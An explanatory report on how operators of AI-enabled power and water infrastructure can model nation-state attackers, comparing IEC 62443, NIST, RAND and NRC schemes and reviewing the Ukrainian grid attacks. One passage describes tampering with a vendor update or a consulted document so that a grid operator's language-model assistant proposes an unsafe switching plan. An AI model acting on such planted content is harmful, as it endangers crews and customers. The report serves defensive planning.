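# Planning for nation-state attackers in AI-enabled critical infrastructure

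## What is an adversary model, and what does AI add to critical infrastructure?

An adversary model is a written description of the attacker that a system's owner plans to withstand. It covers what the attacker wants, knows and can reach, how much time and money they will spend, and how much risk they will accept. Cryptographers and machine-learning researchers write such models to test their designs. Operators of power grids and water systems need one before they can decide which protections to buy.

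Infrastructure operators need an adversary model early because their equipment lasts a long time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) puts the life of ordinary office computing components at three to five years and that of industrial control equipment often at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. A controller that a utility installs in 2026 may still be running in 2041. Nobody can say today who will attack it in that time, so the utility has to assume an attacker. Even if it never writes the assumption down, it makes one every time it approves or refuses a purchase. Rosenthal, Maniatis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in *Notes On The Design Of An Internet Adversary*, which draws on their redesign of part of LOCKSS, a system for preserving digital documents. They held that a defence must start from a realistic assessment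 of the adversary's capabilities, found no evident consensus on what those should be, and settled on a conservative assessment of their own.

### Infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously affect public safety, the economy, national security or essential services. These include energy, water, transport, communications, healthcare and finance, according to *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI security in critical infrastructure by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's science agency.

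Information technology (IT) handles an infrastructure operator's email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the direct work in OT. A PLC is a small industrial computer that engineers program with instructions for timing, counting, logic and feedback control. At a pumping station, a PLC might read a pressure sensor and automatically start a pump whenever the pressure drops below a set value.

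OT now uses many of the same operating systems and network protocols as IT, but its owners cannot maintain it the same way. They have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the operator must test a software update before anyone installs it. Many OT systems run operating systems that their vendors no longer patch, and NIST notes that some lack encryption, error logging or password protection. An attacker can therefore exploit a software flaw for much longer in a substation than in an office.

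### The parts of an adversary model

Different fields define attackers differently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for machine-learning models, requires evaluators to state the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Its reason is that without those assumptions, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since some imaginable attacker always wins. *Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025), on distributed ledgers, adds the conditions under which the adversary may act, which can limit its capabilities. In that scheme, a passive attacker only listens to messages, while an active one may also intercept and alter them.

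An adversary model for a physical system has to cover more. *CPDY* (2016) reviews earlier attacker profiles for systems that join computers to machinery, which describe an attacker by properties such as distance from the plant, knowledge of its physics, tools, financial support and preference for staying hidden. It then turns these properties into rules. For instance, an attacker with physical access to a tank can raise its pressure by heating it, without sending any network messages.

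The fullest description written for utilities comes from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Categorizing Threat*, separate an attacker's commitment (determination, secrecy and time) from the attacker's resources (technical staff, knowledge and access). Combining these schemes gives seven entries for a planner to fill in:

- Aims: what the attacker is trying to bring about, such as theft of data, a short blackout or lasting damage to equipment.
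- Access: what the attacker can already reach, or could arrange to reach. Duggan and colleagues include a coerced employee here as well as a poorly protected network.
- Knowledge: what the attacker has learned about this particular system, including its diagrams, settings and physical behaviour.
- Skills: general proficiency, which the Sandia scheme rates separately for computers and for physical systems.
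- Resources: people, equipment and money. Duggan and colleagues treat money as a multiplier, because it is hard to convert into capability and because buying outside help can make an attacker easier to detect.
- Patience: how long the attacker can prepare, from days to decades.
- Tolerance for being caught: whether exposure, arrest or retaliation would make the attacker stop.

One of their cases shows how this works for an attacker of modest means. Joseph Konopka, who went by "Dr. Chaos", pleaded guilty in December 2002 to six federal felonies, including arson and interfering with computers. He had recruited followers in a chat room, and the group apparently vandalised power substations and damaged communications equipment. The estimated cost was $2.5 million to $3 million. His stated motive was a sense of intellectual superiority. Duggan and colleagues inferred moderate determination, at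 least moderate knowledge of both computers and physical systems, low to moderate access, few people and little planning time. This profile would fit anyone with the same means, whatever their motive, so a substation fence that stops one such attacker will probably stop the others.

This is why the Sandia researchers leave the attacker's name out. They complained that defenders kept chasing the "threat of the day", and that a name brings in assumptions from the news. They also had a practical reason, which was that most detailed information about the more capable attackers is classified, but an intelligence agency can give a utility a description of capability that names no one. In *Cyber Threat Metrics*, a later Sandia report, Mateski, Trevino and colleagues (2012) object specifically to labels such as "nation states" and "hacktivists", because they reinforce preconceptions about motive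 and resources and make it harder to understand what the attacker can do. AI has strengthened this objection. Thapa and colleagues grant that naming types of actor helps to set priorities, but point out that it misses how AI expands and changes what each type can do.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

Capability is what an attacker can do, intent is what the attacker wants to do, and opportunity is whether there is a way into the target at the right moment. Duggan and colleagues concede that a weak attacker can sometimes match the result of a strong one through an unprotected flaw, good timing or luck. Opportunity can therefore make up for missing capability. Operators have the most control over opportunity, since it depends on their own doors, passwords and network connections.

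Adversary models differ in how far they separate capability from intent. The Sandia scheme counts determination as a sign of capability, which is reasonable if the two usually rise together. Mateski and colleagues compare it with a scheme from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, that rates capability, intent and targeting (how narrowly and persistently the attacker pursues one organisation) separately. The MITRE scheme can describe an attacker with high capability but little present interest in the target, which the Sandia profiles cannot. This combination matters a good deal to an operator worried about states, because a foreign government that may have no wish to cut off a particular city's power this year can change its mind faster than the operator can replace its controllers.

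NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* defines risk as typically a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it will occur, with threat as one input alongside vulnerability, impact and existing conditions. An adversary model supplies only part of the threat input and contains no probability, so it is not an estimate of risk. A rural water company and the electricity supplier of a capital city could adopt the same adversary model and still face very different risks.

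The likelihood of a deliberate attack is especially hard to estimate because attackers, unlike storms, respond to safeguards by changing their target or waiting, which NIST calls threat shifting. A long period without attacks may mean that nobody is interested or that an attacker is waiting. NIST therefore treats any risk assessment as valid only for a limited time. An adversary model also goes out of date, but more slowly if it describes attackers' capabilities than if it lists the current suspects.

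### Where AI sits in an infrastructure operator

Engineers commonly describe an industrial operator's networks with the Purdue model, which arranges them in layers from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, sorts established and potential uses of AI by layer.

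| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplies data for training predictive models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room software and operator screens | Predictive models that detect early equipment trouble and alert operators |
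| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past readings) and operations software | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT and data analysis | Language models and AI agents for workflows; joint analysis of IT and OT data for threats |

Predictive models are typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the control network. But suppliers have begun to build AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to function.

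Utilities most readily report using AI for forecasting and maintenance. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) lists both uses, and Utility Dive's collection *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the utility Santee Cooper is moving towards AI-driven forecasting with Google. The same collection reports that New York is auditing its utilities' use of AI, citing the risk of a "growing dependency".

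AI changes an adversary model most in how attackers can gain access, because an attacker who cannot get into a utility may be able to get into one of its suppliers instead. The behaviour of a programmable logic controller (PLC) depends on the instructions an engineer loads into it, but a machine-learning model's behaviour also depends on its training data, the documents it retrieves and software from several companies. Thapa and colleagues call this whole stack the AI supply chain, and warn that a compromise in it can affect many otherwise independent operators at once.

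AI can also make it easier for attackers to learn about a system. Training a model usually involves collecting operational data in one place, and CISA warns that an attacker could use that data to plan a more precisely targeted physical effect. The trained model may also retain voltage and pressure readings that were once short-lived.

AI may also lower an attacker's chance of being caught. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. This is one person's judgement, unsupported by any survey. If it is roughly right, tampering with an AI component would leave investigators little evidence, and even an attacker who badly wants to stay hidden might try it.

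The amount of harm depends on what the AI can do without human involvement. CISA distinguishes passive systems, which make recommendations that people can review like any other proposed change, from active systems, which directly influence control. A problem in an active system can escalate before operators notice it.

### An example: a distributor with three AI components

The example from here on is an invented electricity distributor, which takes power from the high-voltage transmission grid and delivers it to 500,000 customers over local lines. Control room staff can open and close substation switches remotely. The company has added a load forecaster, an anomaly detector and a language-model assistant, none of which can operate a switch by itself.

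The forecaster predicts the next day's demand at each substation. The anomaly detector monitors a copy of the control network's traffic and raises an alert when the traffic departs from its usual pattern. The assistant drafts switching plans, which are ordered lists of the switches to open and close so that a crew can work safely on a line or power can flow around a fault. A separate grid-analysis program checks each draft for overloads, and a control-room engineer approves it and carries it out.

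| Component | Purdue level | What it can affect | Who can change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load forecaster | 3 | How the company arranges its network for the next day and when it schedules maintenance | The company's data team; the weather-data supplier; anyone who can alter stored meter readings |
| Anomaly detector | 2 | What operators notice: a missed alert can hide an intruder, and repeated false alarms teach staff to ignore it | The company's OT engineers, who set its thresholds; its vendor; anyone who can shape the traffic from which it learns what is normal |
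| Switching assistant | 4 | The plan that an engineer sees first, and through it the supply to customers and the safety of crews | Its vendor, through updates; the vendor's own model supplier; anyone who can edit the manuals and network records it consults |

Researchers have built systems similar to the assistant, which may seem the least plausible of these. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) trains a language model to propose which transmission lines to open when a utility shuts off power to reduce wildfire risk. The model learns to imitate a mathematical optimiser's decisions and produces a candidate plan that existing grid-analysis tools can check. *Grid-Orch* (2026) applies a language model to the analysis of distribution grids. It is designed to be able to run entirely on the utility's own premises, because OT networks routinely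 block outgoing traffic to cloud services. The example distributor has avoided that restriction by putting its assistant on the business network and exporting records to it, but this also puts a detailed map of the grid outside the control network.

Human approval limits what a corrupted assistant can do, but how much is uncertain. Thapa and colleagues describe a scenario in which an adversary tampers with a vendor's update or with a document that a grid operator's assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. A tired engineer under time pressure accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The grid operator's analysis program would catch many such plans, but it reads the same network records as the assistant. If someone has altered those records, a dangerous plan can pass the check.

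The distributor's own staff run its forecaster and set the thresholds on its detector, but a vendor's staff update its assistant, using systems the distributor cannot inspect. The distributor therefore has to state in its adversary model, under access, whether the assumed attacker can compromise the vendor.

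## How do standards and regulators describe a state attacker?

The distributor could borrow its adversary model from any of four published descriptions that cover attackers up to the level of a state: the industrial standard IEC 62443, NIST's guide to risk assessment, RAND's scale of operational capacity, and the design basis threat that US nuclear plants must be able to defend against. These descriptions have different purposes and use different units, so a "4" in one scheme does not correspond to a "4" in another.

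### IEC 62443: four levels and no named attacker

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 62443, a family of standards for securing industrial automation and control systems, which include most OT. Equipment makers certify products against it, and operators cite it in purchasing contracts. Each of its four security levels represents protection against a particular kind of violation.

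| Level | Violation | Means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC SL 1 | Casual or coincidental | – | – | – | – |
| IEC SL 2 | Intentional | Simple | Low | Generic | Low |
| IEC SL 3 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control | Moderate |
| IEC SL 4 | Intentional | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control | High |

IEC SL 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, such as an operator who opens the wrong screen and changes a setting. Deliberate attack begins at IEC SL 2, and attackers with knowledge of industrial control begin at IEC SL 3. The attacker at IEC SL 4 has the same means and skills as at IEC SL 3, but more resources and higher motivation. The definitions don't quantify resources or motivation, so readers can't tell how many people or how much money separate "moderate" resources from "extended" ones.

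The definitions of the IEC security levels do not mention governments, criminals or any other type of attacker, although vendors and consultants often describe IEC SL 4 as protection against "nation states". A wealthy criminal group that hired control engineers would fit IEC SL 4 as well as an intelligence service would. Describing the level in terms of nation states brings back the assumptions that led the Sandia researchers to leave names out.

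The four attributes also rise together in the table, but in real attackers they often don't. A disgruntled control engineer has the skills and motivation of IEC SL 4 but almost no money or staff. A criminal group may have plenty of money and staff but know nothing about substations. Neither fits a row of the table, so the planner has to decide which attribute counts most.

Operators apply the levels to zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and to the connections between zones. They use each level in three ways:

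- The target level is the protection that the operator decides a zone needs, after a risk assessment.
- The capability level is the protection that a product or system can provide when somebody configures it properly, without help from other safeguards.
- The achieved level is the protection that the installed system actually provides.

The rules for logging in show how the target, certified and achieved levels can differ. IEC SL 1 requires a system to identify and authenticate its human users, and IEC SL 2 requires it to do so for each person individually. IEC SL 3 adds multifactor authentication (more than one proof of identity) for anyone connecting over an untrusted network, and IEC SL 4 extends this to every network. Suppose the distributor sets a target of IEC SL 3 for the zone that contains its switch controls, and buys software certified to that level. If the night shift then shares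 one account, the achieved level for logging in is only IEC SL 1.

A single number can also leave out important detail, because an operator may set a different level for each of the standard's seven groups of requirements: identification and authentication, control over what users may do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability. The distributor might choose IEC SL 3 for integrity and IEC SL 1 for confidentiality in a zone where a false reading could cause an outage but a leaked one would matter much less.

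The IEC standard defines the attacker loosely and the requirements in detail, and leaves the operator to choose a security level (SL). This works reasonably well for purchasing, but it gives little help to a planner who wants to know what an attacker at SL 4 could do to a language model vendor.

### NIST: capability, intent and targeting

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* rates an adversary's capability, intent and targeting separately. It lists nation-states as a threat source, alongside individuals, groups and organisations such as competitors and suppliers, but gives them no preset rating. The assessor still has to rate the particular adversary on each of the three scales. In shortened form, the scales are as follows.

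| Rating | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources; can create openings for continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function; hides only as far as the goal requires | Uses reconnaissance and earlier attacks to pursue one organisation persistently, including through its suppliers and partners |
| High | Sophisticated expertise and significant resources; can mount several coordinated attacks | Wants to impede critical parts of a core function, or to be in position to do so later; very concerned to stay hidden | Uses reconnaissance to pursue one organisation persistently, including its key employees |
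| Moderate | Moderate expertise and resources; can mount several successful attacks | Wants a foothold from which to take or alter particular information or disrupt computers; concerned to stay hidden | Uses public information to pursue particular high-value organisations |
| Low | Limited expertise and resources | Wants sensitive information or disruption; unconcerned about detection | Chooses a class of high-value organisations and looks for easy targets within it |
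| Very low | Very limited expertise and resources | Wants to disrupt or deface; unconcerned about detection | May have no particular target |

On the intent scale, an adversary who gains access in peacetime and keeps it for later use (pre-positioning) rates "high". One who is ready to destroy a core function now, and worries less about exposure, rates "very high". A state could move from one rating to the other in a day, using the same people and access.

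An adversary rated "very high" on the targeting scale pursues an organisation through its suppliers. If the distributor gives its assumed attacker this rating, its adversary model includes a compromise of the assistant's vendor.

NIST offers the scales as examples that organisations can tailor, and the difference between "sophisticated" and "very sophisticated" expertise depends on the assessor's judgement, so two utilities could easily rate the same adversary differently. NIST also gives each level a numerical range: 96 to 100 for very high, 80 to 95 for high, 21 to 79 for moderate, 5 to 20 for low and 0 to 4 for very low. These numbers only rank adversaries, so a rating of 90 does not mean twice the capability of a rating of 45.

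Assessors use the three ratings to estimate how likely the adversary is to start an attack, then combine that with the likelihood that the attack would do harm. A low intent rating therefore lowers the estimated risk, even if the capability rating is very high. This method suits a yearly risk assessment, but not the purchase of controllers that may still be in use after a government's intentions change.

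### RAND: people, time and money

Of the four, only RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes figures for the attackers it describes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could prevent the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged.

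| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access |
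| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but fewer resources |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
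| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

RAND treats the figures as rough equivalents, so an OC4 operation is at most about as capable as 100 such people working for a year. The titles are only illustrations, and the definitions override them. The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can.

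RAND's classes describe operations, and a single state runs operations of many sizes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber nations can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Some states could hardly mount an OC5 operation. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea invests around $400 million to $800 million in cyber operations. A single operation at the upper limit of OC5 would cost more than that entire investment, though the cost would be spread over several years. The term "state attacker" therefore covers at least two of RAND's classes, and a minor job that a state gives to one contractor could fall in OC2.

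OC4's budget of $10 million for 100 people for a year comes to $100,000 each, which leaves little for tools after salaries. Its strength comes mostly from what the last column of the table lists. RAND points out that states reuse attack tools and infrastructure, so one more operation costs far less than starting from scratch. A planner who assumes that nobody would buy a $500,000 flaw to attack a local distributor overlooks attackers who already own the flaw.

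#### How far the experts agreed

RAND consulted experts to build the scale. For the study as a whole, it interviewed 32 people: government information security specialists, prominent security industry figures, current and former staff of leading AI companies, and two experts on insider threats. They helped estimate, from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed with each of 38 attack methods, though most commented on only a minority of the methods. The published scores are a "center of mass" of their opinions, not an exact average.

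The experts agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They differed little over ordinary digital intrusion but widely over methods that few attackers use and few academics study, including physical entry, human intelligence and attacks through suppliers. Two of the most disputed were side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a device's stray radio emissions, and access to large numbers of zero-days (flaws for which no fix exists).

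This disagreement is hard to resolve because the evidence is mostly secret. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders who count known incidents will therefore underestimate what states can do. They also can't check the claims of insiders, who may be overestimating it. The scale's own experts were least sure about the part that matters most for a state attacker.

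RAND's scores also depend on the scenario the experts considered, in which an attacker wants to copy a file from an average technology company with only basic security. For an attacker who wants to black out a city, stealing files may be only the first step, and the operation also needs people who understand protective relays and power flow. RAND's examples of the professions available to an OC4 operation are cybersecurity, human intelligence and physical operations. The figures for people, time and money can carry over to a power grid, but someone would need to make a new estimate of what those resources could achieve there.

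#### The scale applied to a second asset

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the OC1 to OC5 attacker classes, unchanged, to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. People can leak these insights in conversation as well as in files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts, through a workshop in May 2025 and separate written contributions, what attackers in each class could do against this new asset. The result was a list of 44 attack methods, six of them new. Eavesdropping and glimpsing a screen were minor steps in stealing enormous weight files, but they are serious threats in themselves to algorithmic insights.

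The researchers then defined five "insight security levels", each meant to thwart the OC class of the same number, just as RAND SL1 to SL5 do for model weights. They describe the fifth level more cautiously than the fourth. A system at the fourth level "can likely thwart" most OC4 operations, while one at the fifth "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations. An organisation may choose different levels for different assets, for example the fourth for its weights and the second for its techniques.

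The experts largely agreed on what the two lowest levels should contain, but again disagreed about the highest ones. They split, partly by career, over advanced physical measures meant to counter state attackers, such as soundproofing and shielding against stray emissions. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential. Neither group could settle the matter with public evidence, which is probably why each kept to the view of its profession.

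### The US nuclear design basis threat

The operators of US nuclear power plants cannot choose their attacker. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, sets a design basis threat, and each plant must be able to defend against it with "high assurance". The threat appears in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.1). The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule in which the agency revised it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, contains one description for sabotage that could release radiation and a nearly identical one for the theft of weapons-usable material. The attackers in the sabotage version have these attributes:

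- They have good training, including military skills, and are willing to kill or be killed.
- They know enough about the plant to identify the equipment or locations that matter.
- They can attack as one group, as several groups, or as individuals at separate entry points.
- They have help from inside, which may be passive (information) or active (disabling alarms or joining the violence).
- They carry automatic weapons with silencers, explosives and incapacitating agents, and can arrive by land or water.
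- They may use a vehicle bomb or a waterborne bomb, alone or together with an assault.

Besides the assault force, the NRC lists "an internal threat" and "a cyber attack". It added the cyber attack in 2007 but expected no additional burden on existing plants, because it had already ordered plants to address computer vulnerabilities in 2002 and had included cyber threats in its 2003 orders. It described the cyber threat as the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers to alter or destroy data and code, deny access, and stop the computers and the equipment they control from working.

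That explanation covers what the attack could do but includes almost nothing about who could carry it out. The public rule describes armed attackers with military training and silencers, but it does not specify the cyber attacker's skills, numbers, budget or patience.

Some of what is missing may be in secret documents. The NRC keeps specifics such as weapons and ammunition in "adversary characteristics documents" and regulatory guides, which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. These specifics come largely from intelligence, and NRC staff also analysed hundreds of terrorist attacks to decide the size of the assault force. The NRC considers tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, rather than the worst attack imaginable, because there is no limit to what people can imagine.

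The NRC can revise the secret documents without public notice, as long as it stays within the wording of 10 CFR 73.1. While the agency was drafting the rule, several commenters called this secret rulemaking, and industry representatives objected that a change in the details could alter what plants had to build. The NRC replied that the secret documents were only guidance, that publishing them would help attackers, and that all the binding requirements were in the public text, which has only three words on cyber attacks.

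#### The duty to protect computers

Federal regulation 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires each nuclear power plant to provide high assurance that it has adequately protected its computers and networks against cyber attacks "up to and including the design basis threat". The duty covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and any supporting equipment whose compromise would harm those functions. Plants must be able to detect an attack, respond, limit its effects and recover. They must also evaluate changes to protected systems before making them. An AI component connected to a safety system would fall under the duty because of what it could affect.

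The duty was still in force in July 2026, but the NRC has proposed changing the rules around it. A presidential order of May 2025 directed the agency to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in reactor security and respond to credible risks. In June 2026 the agency proposed replacing prescriptive security requirements, including some on cybersecurity, with ones that set the result a plant must achieve (NRC, 2026). It estimated net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all for industry. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2026) objected that plant owners could dramatically weaken their defences against terrorists. The proposal was probably still pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major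 change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order.

The description of the attacker matters more when requirements specify results rather than particular measures. An operator can install a required barrier without knowing who might attack the plant, but to show that its defences would work, it has to know which attackers they are meant to stop.

### Attack by an enemy of the United States

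Nuclear operators also have an exemption that seems to free them from defending against state attackers at all. Under 10 CFR 50.13, a licensee need not provide design features or other measures "for the specific purpose" of protection against attack by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The NRC's predecessor adopted the rule in 1967, amid concern that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida. The NRC explained 40 years later that the rule was meant to make clear that private companies did not have to defend against attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

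Read literally, the exemption in 10 CFR 50.13 depends on who the attacker is, whereas the design basis threat is defined by what the attacker can do. During the 2007 revision, commenters asked how the two related. Some said that "enemy of the state" had become too ambiguous to use, and asked why the exemption would not cover a group like al-Qaeda. Industry representatives argued that the design basis threat already matched the most that private guards could resist, and that any increase would conflict with the exemption.

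The NRC based the design basis threat (DBT) on attackers' capability, and wrote that it does not depend on their identity, sponsorship or nationality. The plant is responsible for attacks within the DBT's range, and any attack outside it is "beyond-DBT", whether or not the people behind it count as enemies of the United States. Because the NRC held that "beyond-DBT" and "enemy of the United States" are not equivalent, it could strengthen the DBT without necessarily changing the exemption for enemy attacks, particularly if private forces gained better means of defence.

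#### Where the operator's duty ends

The NRC limited the design basis threat to the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend against. Its main reason for having a limit was that private guards may not legally own the most powerful weapons, so it would be unreasonable to require them to defeat an attacker whom only those weapons could stop. Some commenters suspected that the real reason was cost. The NRC denied this and accepted that the law forbids it to consider cost when deciding what protection is adequate.

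Several commenters wanted a clear boundary between the plant's responsibilities and the government's. The NRC answered that a fixed boundary was "neither possible nor desirable". It preferred that plants, police and federal agencies plan their responses together. It also expected a plant's guards to keep resisting an attack that exceeded the design basis threat, though with gradually declining effectiveness.

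The NRC relies on the government to stop an attack by aircraft and on the plant to limit the damage. Shooting down an airliner takes military weapons, so the NRC left that to the armed forces, and it left the prevention of hijackings to the aviation authorities. About 820 comments supported some form of a proposal to surround reactors with steel beams and cables, but the NRC rejected it. It did require plants to prepare for the fires and explosions that a crash could cause, and to keep the fuel cool afterwards.

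#### Can the line hold for a cyber attack?

Under the NRC's reading, a nuclear plant must protect a control system against any attack within the design basis threat, and a later finding that a foreign government was behind the attack would not by itself excuse a failure. An exemption that depended on the attacker's identity would be useless to engineers who found malicious code in the system and could not tell who put it there. They would have to respond before anyone knew whether a government was responsible, and they would have had to design the system years earlier.

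The line is still much harder to locate for a cyberattack than for an armed assault. A fighter aircraft is plainly beyond what guards can handle, but malicious code has no equally obvious marker, since a state may use a published flaw that a criminal could also have used. Investigators may need months to learn how much skill and money an intrusion took, and the limit they would compare that with is not in the public text.

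The NRC's reason for the limit also applies less well to computers. Private operators cannot legally own anti-aircraft missiles, but they are allowed to monitor their networks, test their backups and keep manual controls. They lack secret intelligence about attackers and the authority to break into attackers' systems, and they may be unable to find tampering deep inside a supplier's product. These are good reasons to give the government part of the work, but the operator is still responsible for limiting the damage once an attacker is inside.

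The NRC's division of responsibility for aircraft attacks therefore suits cyber attacks better than one based on the attacker's nationality. The government can warn operators and act against the attackers abroad, but only the operator can make sure that a pump still runs when its controller no longer responds to commands. The operator's share of the work is larger for cyber attacks than for aircraft attacks, because the air force may intercept an airliner before it arrives, while no government force normally stands between an intruder and a plant's network.

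The exemption covers measures taken for the specific purpose of resisting an enemy of the United States. A backup control panel that also helps against a criminal, a disgruntled employee or a software fault does not have that specific purpose, so the exemption does not cover it. The exemption could still apply to a measure that only a state attack would justify, such as shielding a control room to keep attackers from capturing its stray emissions.

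### One attacker on four scales

Suppose a foreign intelligence service assigns 100 people and $10 million to a year-long operation against the example distributor. Its team includes people who understand distribution grids. It wants lasting access to the control network, partly through the vendor of the switching assistant, for possible use in a crisis, and it wants to stay hidden until then.

| Scheme | Where the attacker falls | Where the scales do not line up |
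|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 | Probably IEC SL 4 | "Extended" resources have no figure, so an assessor could argue for IEC SL 3; the level does not show whether the attacker wants disruption now or later |
| NIST | Capability high or very high; intent high; targeting very high | Three ratings with no official way to turn them into an IEC level or an OC class; intent would rise in a crisis while capability stayed the same |
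| RAND | OC4 | Precise about people, time and money, but the class includes no motive and RAND's feasibility scores concern theft |
| Nuclear design basis threat | No level; a cyber attack is within the public description, up to a secret limit | An attack is either inside or outside the range; the rule does not apply to an electricity distributor, and neither does the exemption |

If the same service expanded the operation to 1,000 people and $1 billion over several years, the operation would move from OC4 to OC5. Its IEC level would stay at 4 because the IEC scale stops at SL 4, and NIST's capability scale also stops at "very high". If the service cut the operation to one capable contractor for a few weeks, the operation would drop to OC2. The service's intent could remain "high" on NIST's scale in both cases.

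A distributor that asks its suppliers for protection "against nation states" tells them very little about the attacker it has in mind. Even if it asks for IEC SL 4, they can't tell whether it means RAND's OC4 or OC5, and the budget limits for those two classes differ by a factor of 100.

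## What have state attacks on infrastructure looked like?

Some states have attacked infrastructure using secret software flaws and purpose-built malware, while others have got in with the equipment's default password. The cases here run from a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 to attacks on American water utilities in 2026. For each one, a planner needs to know how the attackers got in, how long they stayed, what they had to know, what they did to the physical system, and whether someone with fewer resources could have done the same.

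### Ukraine: a blackout run from the operators' own software

On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three Ukrainian electricity distributors within 30 minutes, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. It was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power cuts. E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information, and SANS, a security training institute, reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

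The attackers began by emailing Word and Excel files to the companies' office staff. A pop-up prompted readers to enable macros, small programs inside a document, and anyone who agreed installed the BlackEnergy 3 malware. This did not depend on a software flaw, and E-ISAC and SANS saw no exploit code anywhere in the incident. The attackers then stole passwords and entered the control networks through the companies' own remote connections, which apparently did not require a second proof of identity. The malware itself could not have caused the outage, and on the day, the attackers opened the breakers with the same control software that the operators used.

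Other parts of the operation took more skill. The attackers wrote malicious firmware for communication devices in the substations, which left the devices beyond repair. They scheduled an outage through the companies' backup power supplies, erased computers, and flooded one call centre with thousands of calls so that customers couldn't report the blackout. They also adapted their methods to each company's defences. E-ISAC and SANS thought the attackers' greatest strength was their long reconnaissance and close coordination, rather than any of these techniques. Nobody seems to have been monitoring the control networks continuously, and that gap would have let the attackers stay inside for six months or more.

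The distributors restored power within hours by switching to manual operation, but their control systems were still limited two months later. E-ISAC and SANS rated the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and reached a small share of the country's consumers. They thought the three companies were attractive targets because operators could open breakers remotely at many substations, as the example distributor's operators also can.

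Ukraine's security service blamed Russia for the 2015 cyberattack on the country's power grid. *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a legal reference work by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, lists Sandworm as the suspected attacker. The United States has since tied that group to Russian military intelligence.

In December 2016 attackers cut power again, this time to part of Kyiv for about an hour. *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2017) examines the malware they reportedly used. Unlike BlackEnergy 3, it could send commands to grid equipment by itself, in the protocols that substations use. The tool was more advanced, but the outage was shorter than the one a year earlier, when attackers had worked the operators' screens by hand.

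### Triton: tampering with a safety system

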